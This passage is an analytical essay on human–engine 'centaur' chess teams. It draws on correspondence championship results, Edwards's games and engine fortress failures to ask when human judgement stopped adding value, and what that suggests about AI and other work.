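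A quiet move may look natural to a grandmaster because he has misjudged the position, and the engine's strange alternative may refute his idea. The same error then makes him more confident just when he should defer to the engine. On the first set of AlphaZero puzzles, which were chosen to be hard, the four grandmasters would usually have replaced the engine's move.

Ciancarini and Pareschi describe human intervention on individual moves as an "asymmetric error channel" when the engine is much stronger, because the human has few chances to improve the engine's choice and many to spoil it. But direct evidence from chess is limited, as only seven of their 84 core studies measured synergy between humans and AI.

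When the human is much weaker than the engine, the case against overruling it is stronger than the case for. The examples in favor show that some overrules are correct, but by the break-even calculation, overruling helps only if the human can pick out those cases with few false alarms. No experiment with a strong engine has shown people doing that. Trusting the engine when it is wrong can also hurt the team, but a team that follows the engine on every move is no weaker than the engine.

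### Testing a doubt before acting on it

A human who doubts the engine's choice can still test his own move without overruling the engine. As in freestyle chess, he enters the move and lets the engine search from there. If the engine now rates his move higher, he has corrected its choice without having to overrule it. If it still rates the move lower after a long search, he can play through the refutation and often see what he had missed. He needs to overrule the engine only when he finds a flaw in the refutation or has a reason that the engine's evaluation doesn't cover.

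A team could also measure whether its overrules help. It would record each one during play and later have a stronger engine, or the same engine with far more time, score both the human's move and the engine's. The team would need about 50 overrules that changed the expected score to distinguish a human who is right 70 per cent of the time from one who is right 83 per cent of the time. The record should include the size of each gain and loss, because a player who is right in nine overrules out of ten can still lose more from the wrong one than he gained from the other nine.

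## Correspondence chess with modern engines

Correspondence players have plenty of time to enter a doubtful move and let the engine search from there. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and the time limit in its *World Championship 29 Final* was 10 moves in 50 days. A final lasts two or three years. The ICCF kept running these finals while home engines improved from useful assistants to being far stronger than any human player, so the finals are the longest-running test of centaur play.

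Correspondence finals have one serious weakness as a test of human and engine teams, which is that no engine plays alone. Nearly every entrant is a human using an engine, so a final only compares these teams with one another.

### Arno Nickel against Hydra

One early match set a centaur against an engine alone. In September 2004 Nickel, the correspondence grandmaster who also reported on the freestyle tournaments, began two games against the chess supercomputer Hydra and won both. According to Nickel's notes, the players had 20 days for the game plus 2 days for each move. Hydra examined about 40 million positions a second, so it could examine almost seven trillion in two days.

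On 29 March 2005, Hydra resigned the game in which Nickel had White. Nickel thinks Hydra should have prepared on move 23 to attack his centre with its f-pawn. It pushed its a-pawn instead, and three moves later he had a pawn on f6, next to Black's king. After exchanges he put a knight on d4, where Black could not drive it away. Hydra's next moves looked logical but created no real pressure, and Nickel's rooks then broke through against its weak back rank.

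In *Adams can beat Hydra!*, an interview with Reimund Lutzenberger, Nickel said that once a machine misevaluates a quiet position, deeper calculation won't correct the error. He expected the English grandmaster Michael Adams to draw or even win a six-game match against a faster version of Hydra. Adams, then seventh in the world, lost 5½–½ (ChessBase, *Adams vs Hydra*, 2005). He had no engine and only hours for each game, while Nickel had used engines and had months. This suggests that Nickel's success against Hydra owed at least as much to his engines and thinking time as to his judgement of Hydra's weaknesses.

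Two games are also very few. In *Das Fernschach lebt*, Nickel describes another correspondence match from about the same time, against six anonymous engines, in which he was losing 3½–1½ with one game unfinished. He and the engines each scored 3½ points in the seven finished games of the two matches.

### How the wins disappeared

Players once needed many wins to take a world championship final. Hans Berliner finished the fifth final, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* shows that Marjan Šemrl still won six of his 16 games in the final of 2009 to 2011. Aleksandr Dronov of Russia won three titles, and his scores also fell. The database page *Aleksandr Dronov* lists 11½ points in the 22nd final and 9½ in both the 27th and the 29th.

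The table shows the finals since 2015 for which full results are available. The shares are arithmetic from the federation's results.

| Final | Finished games | Draws | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29th, 2015–18 | 136 | 123 | 90% |
| 32nd, 2020–22 | 136 | 119 | 88% |
| 32nd without Steffen Bock's games | 120 | 116 | 97% |
| 33rd, 2022–25 | 136 | 126 | 93% |
| 33rd without Dronov's forfeits | 126 | 126 | 100% |
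| 34th, from December 2024 to August 2026 | about 57 of 105 | all | 100% |

The 32nd final has an extra row because one player, Steffen Bock of Germany, lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*. He probably did not have a losing position in all 13. A contributor to a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, ran a couple of these losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even.

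In the 33rd final, every game was drawn except the ten that Dronov forfeited. He died in December 2023, after drawing his other six. The ten players who had not finished their games with him each received a full point and shared the title with 8½ out of 16. The six who had already drawn with him scored 8 and missed the title, although their other games were also all draws. Tani (2025) calls this outcome "perhaps paradoxical" in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

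The federation then wanted 17 players for the next final but found only 15 who were qualified and willing to play. By 23 August 2026, 54 per cent of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Some of the remaining games may still produce a winner, since players can agree a dull draw early, while an attempt to win goes on for months. The following final is due to start in 2027.

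### What a champion says he contributes

The winner of the 32nd final, the American Jon Edwards, has described his methods in more detail than any other recent champion. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, writes that his new ideas were human and that he checked them with engines. He owns two servers that help him through 16 games at a time, each with its own plan. He says the servers are "nowhere near powerful enough to make the moves".

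Edwards's first contribution is choosing the opening. With White he looks for fixed pawn structures, in which the pawns block each other and both sides manoeuvre slowly, even if the engine scores the position at 0.00. He avoids long forced sequences because the opponent's engine can follow them to a draw. Two of his opponents in the final made that mistake. Thomas Schwetlick chose a forcing line that Edwards had already drawn three times with Black, and Francisco Pessoa allowed exchanges that led to an ending he could not win.

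An engine evaluates both kinds of opening as 0.00. The human adds a guess about where the opponent is more likely to make a mistake. Praggnanandhaa made such a guess in the Ruy Lopez, but his opponent had no engine at the board.

Edwards also makes the engine examine moves that it has rejected. In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, he played 12.Bd3 in a well-known position of the Sicilian Defence. The move seems to lose a piece, because after 12...Qb6 13.Na4 Qa5+ 14.c3 Nxd4 15.Bxd4 b5 Black has trapped the knight on a4. But White can then play 16.Bxh7+, a bishop sacrifice that exposes Black's king and wins by force. Edwards says that engines rejected 12.Bd3 for days but confirmed the win when he restarted them from the position after the sacrifice. Lobanov saw the problem on move 14 and chose another line, but he still lost.

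The sacrifice comes only eight half-moves after 12.Bd3, well within the depth an engine can search. Edwards suspects that engines spend little effort on lines that look lost early in the search, and that they therefore didn't search this one far enough. He noticed the sacrifice because he had written a book about bishop sacrifices on h7. This is a good example of a human judging an engine's reliability, because he knew a type of position in which the engine was likely to be wrong and could give a reason for his move that holds in other games.

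His best-known example from the final itself is less convincing. Against Sergey Osipov, he planned to force Black's b-pawn forward to b3 and then double his rooks against the king. Getting the pawn to b5 took 38 moves. The forum thread *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* quotes a statement that "no computer would consider or find" this sequence. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so Osipov could have claimed a draw first. Edwards tried something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. The plan may well have been too long for an engine's search to find, but the draw doesn't show that it was better than what an engine would have played.

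Edwards was more pessimistic in a journal article from the same year, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He admits that one of his two wins in the final came from a clerical error. He also writes that neural-network engines have changed everything, and that slow manoeuvring in fixed structures may be the main hope left for humans. The win against Lobanov dates from before that change.

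### Whether more computing would do as well

Others think that Edwards's engines drew his games while he only watched. In November 2025, a reader commenting below ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* argued that correspondence chess is no longer necessary because engine tournaments do the same thing without people.

Results from lower levels give this view some support. In one preliminary group listed by ICCF, six players rated from 1938 to 2410 drew all 15 games with one another. Under the Elo formula, the highest-rated of them should score about 0.94 per game against the lowest-rated. If skill still mattered as much as those ratings imply, some of the games should have had a winner. A modern engine may bring a weak player up to the level of a strong one, though one group is a small sample and some ratings may have been out of date.

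Edwards argues that hardware matters. He attributes the Russian team's poor result in the Correspondence Olympiad mainly to sanctions that kept powerful computers from its players. But three Russians were among the ten players who shared the 33rd title, in a final that began in November 2022. Either they had enough computing power, or a draw no longer requires much of it.

His advice on openings is also weak evidence of a human contribution. He warns against playing a favourite but inferior defence with Black, such as his own Kan Sicilian, because it risks a loss. An engine working alone with an opening database has no favourite defences, so a human who follows this advice only avoids making the engine's position worse. Choosing fixed structures with White is more likely to be a real contribution, but it helps only if the opponents make mistakes, and in the 33rd final none of them made a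 losing one.

Edwards dismisses people who say they could draw with correspondence masters by running Stockfish on a laptop. "Were it so simple, let them prove it," he writes. The demand is fair, but it applies equally to his own claim that the best players must not leave the moves to the machine, since he has not entered a tournament and let his servers choose every move.

### A fortress that Stockfish missed

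Engines still misjudge some positions that people understand easily. The best-known kind is the fortress, which the weaker side can hold forever because the stronger side has no way in. Sam Copeland's *10 Positions Chess Engines Just Don't Understand* includes fortresses, closed positions and very long plans. Copeland wrote it when Stockfish 13 was current, and several stronger versions have come out since, so engines may now handle many of his examples.

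The problem was still present in a game from April 2025. Stockfish, playing White against Leela, had a material advantage and an attack on Black's king, and it evaluated the position as almost certainly won. According to The Spectator, Leela then gave up its queen with 47...Qxf5, and after 48.exf5 Bf6 White's queen and rooks had no square from which to enter Black's position. Stockfish moved its pieces around for more than 30 moves, then sacrificed a rook but still could not break through.

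The likely cause is the search horizon. Suppose an engine looks 40 half-moves ahead. In a fortress, the stronger side can shuffle its pieces for 100 half-moves before the opponent can claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. Every line the engine examines therefore ends with the stronger side still far ahead in material, so the engine scores it as winning. A person looks for a way to break through, finds none and stops calculating.

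Edwards used the same kind of knowledge against Carlos Cruzado Duenas. On move 21 the engines of the time recommended castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an ending in which Black could block all progress on the dark squares. Edwards instead played 21.Rb5, which led to an ending with rooks on the board, and he won.

In the April 2025 game, however, an engine found the fortress. A human working with Stockfish alone might have prevented its mistake, but checking Leela's evaluation would have prevented it too. A player could not follow Leela every time either, because Stockfish won the match. The useful skill is knowing which engine to trust in which positions, and the ZackS team claimed to have that skill in 2005.

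### Programs that choose between engines

A program can also take over part of this choice, as Tyler Cowen, an economist who wrote often about centaurs, pointed out in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). He recalls that in the old centaur games the human mostly decided which engine to follow when engines disagreed. Engines then became so strong that this stopped making sense. The choice mattered again once engines of very different designs existed, but by then a program could make it.

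His example is a system by the computer scientist Tom Zahavy and colleagues. They started from AlphaZero and combined up to ten decision-making systems, each trained to follow a different strategy. When one approach gets stuck, the program turns to another. The combination was better than AlphaZero alone, both at playing chess and at solving puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose, in which one side has many extra pieces but cannot use them because the position is locked.

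This is synergy without a human, since the group did better than its original member. Shoresh and Loewenstein's trained manager, which chose between Maia and Leela, is a smaller example. Neither experiment compared the program with a grandmaster choosing among the same engines, so a person might still choose better in some positions. But to support that claim, a person now has to choose better than a program, which is harder than beating a single engine playing alone.

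Programs could also use simple warning signs. If an engine's score stays at +4 for 30 moves without progress on the board, the position may be a fortress. A correspondence player or a short script can check for this by having the engine play both sides for a while.

A player also used to gain an advantage by researching openings in the library harder than his opponent did, but both can now look up many of the same evaluations in a minute. Edwards lists a Chinese database that rates opening moves with a neural network, and a ChessBase service that collects the analysis its users have run.

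### Why draws cannot settle the dispute

A high draw rate in correspondence finals would not show whether teams still need their humans. The finals will be full of draws if no team needs its human, but also if every team needs its human to hold the draw. Chess may be like noughts and crosses, where two people who know the game draw every time, but either would lose if he stopped paying attention.

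The drawn games suggest that no finalist is much better than the others at winning games. If more than about 2.4 per cent of games between them normally had a winner, a run of 126 draws would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. A team that won 2 per cent of its games and drew the rest would score 0.51, equivalent to a lead of about seven rating points. However, the draws would not reveal a contribution that all the teams make equally.

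To measure that, the federation would need to let some engines play without human help, on the same hardware and under names that do not identify them as engines. Even then, getting an answer would be slow because it would take many games. If an engine alone lost 2 per cent of its games because of mistakes that a human partner would catch, it would still have a 72 per cent chance of having no such losses in a 16-game final. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one would require about 150 games, slightly more than nine engines would play at 16 games each.

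Choosing less balanced starting positions would speed this up. In a position that one side can only just hold, a small mistake loses, so more games would have a winner and a human who prevents mistakes would have more chances to show it. A new tie-break, which Edwards says the federation discussed in 2023, could separate players who draw all their games, but it would not show whether the human or the engine had earned the higher place.

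The 33rd final is more informative about whether overruling an engine does harm. If people with days to think regularly overruled their engines and spoiled good positions, some of the 126 games would have had a loser, but all were drawn. The finalists had either stopped overruling their engines in ways that mattered or tested each idea thoroughly enough to avoid losing moves. This falls well short of proving that they met the break-even share calculated earlier, because a wrong overrule that turns a small advantage into an equal position does not show in the result.

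People did lose points for their teams in other ways. Of the 27 decisive games in the last two finished finals, ten resulted from Dronov's death and 13 were Bock's losses. Edwards won one of his two games through a clerical error. An engine running on a server would have avoided at least some of these losses.

### When the human contribution ended

Estimates of how long centaurs were better than engines alone range from less than ten years to almost twenty, partly because of differences in thinking time. In the freestyle tournaments, with about an hour per game, engines playing alone already reached the top places in 2006 and 2007, only eight or nine years after Kasparov and Topalov's match in León.

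Humans continued to contribute for longer in correspondence chess than in faster games played with engines. Edwards found 12.Bd3 in 2017, almost twenty years after León, and Lobanov's engine had not flagged the move. Dronov won his third title in the final that ended in 2018. He would have been unlikely to win so often if the finalists had all been equal by then, though he could have owed his success to better hardware or opening files as well as to better judgement.

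There is less evidence after that. Excluding Bock's games, the 32nd final had only four winners, and nobody won a game on the board in the 33rd. Human ideas seem to have stopped winning games at the highest level sometime between 2017 and 2022. They may have stopped being useful at the same time, or they may still prevent losses, which the results wouldn't show.

### What people have concluded about other work

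Kasparov and Cowen both took the centaurs as a model for work in general. Cowen's book *Average Is Over* (2013) helped spread the idea that people working with machines would outperform either alone. Early chess results gave him some support, since the ZackS team beat stronger players who also used engines. But the advantage depended on engines making mistakes that a person could find, and volunteers and companies kept removing those mistakes. By 2024, Cowen himself had written that the centaur strategy no longer worked.

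The pseudonymous essayist Gwern had attacked the idea much earlier, in remarks that avturchin (2018) copied to the forum LessWrong in *Gwern about centaurs*. He called it "very irresponsible" to encourage complacency with the centaur example, because engines would obviously keep improving until the human became a liability. He wrote that the centaur era "lasted barely a decade" in chess and that in Go it lasted a year at best.

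His figure for chess fits the tournament record for games that last an hour, but it fits badly for correspondence games, where after almost two decades a human could still find a winning idea that engines had rejected. His word "liability" is harder to judge. A few centaurs lost games in the 32nd final, though nobody knows whether an engine alone would have held those positions. In the 33rd, no centaur lost a game over the board. He was right about the direction, and neither of the last two finals has produced a clear case of a human idea winning a game.

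A commenter named norswap objected that no one can generalise so easily from a game with fixed rules and complete information to all human work. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had done so first, when they liked the conclusion. That is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection, which would apply equally to pessimistic conclusions drawn from chess.

Edwards nevertheless draws a pessimistic lesson from his world title. He calls correspondence chess a "canary in the coal mine" and expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers to come under pressure within a decade. His experience supports his pessimism about chess. In about five years he went from beating a national champion with a prepared idea to winning the world title with two wins, one of them an accident. He gives no evidence that accounting will follow the same course, and a doctor's work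 has no equivalent of the drawn game, where extra skill no longer changes the result.

The most recent comparison comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, reported in Spanish by Infobae, he said that software is already in its centaur phase, which may increase demand for software engineers but could be very short. Infobae describes a cycle in which AI first does part of the work under human supervision, then does all of it under supervision, and finally needs no supervision. It says this cycle lasted 15 or 20 years in chess and might last only a few in programming.

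In correspondence chess, a reasonable estimate is that teams of a human and an engine (centaurs) kept an advantage over engines alone for fifteen to twenty years, counting from Deep Blue's victory in 1997 or the León match in 1998. That looks too long for games of an hour. Nobody has directly measured when the advantage ended, because the big freestyle series stopped in 2008 and every entrant in the correspondence finals includes a human. Infobae's statement that no centaur can compete with an AI alone today is wrong as worded, because a centaur that accepts every engine move plays exactly as well as the engine.

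Chess provides little evidence for or against Amodei's prediction that the phase will be much shorter in software. The phase in chess lasted as long as it did partly because hobbyists and small companies could improve engines only so fast, and Gwern thought serious research would have shortened it. A shorter phase is therefore plausible where companies invest heavily. Chess cannot be used to test the claim about jobs, because nobody hires correspondence players. Entries for the preliminaries of the correspondence championship rose by 23 per cent in 2026, but this is not evidence about jobs because the entrants were playing for pleasure.
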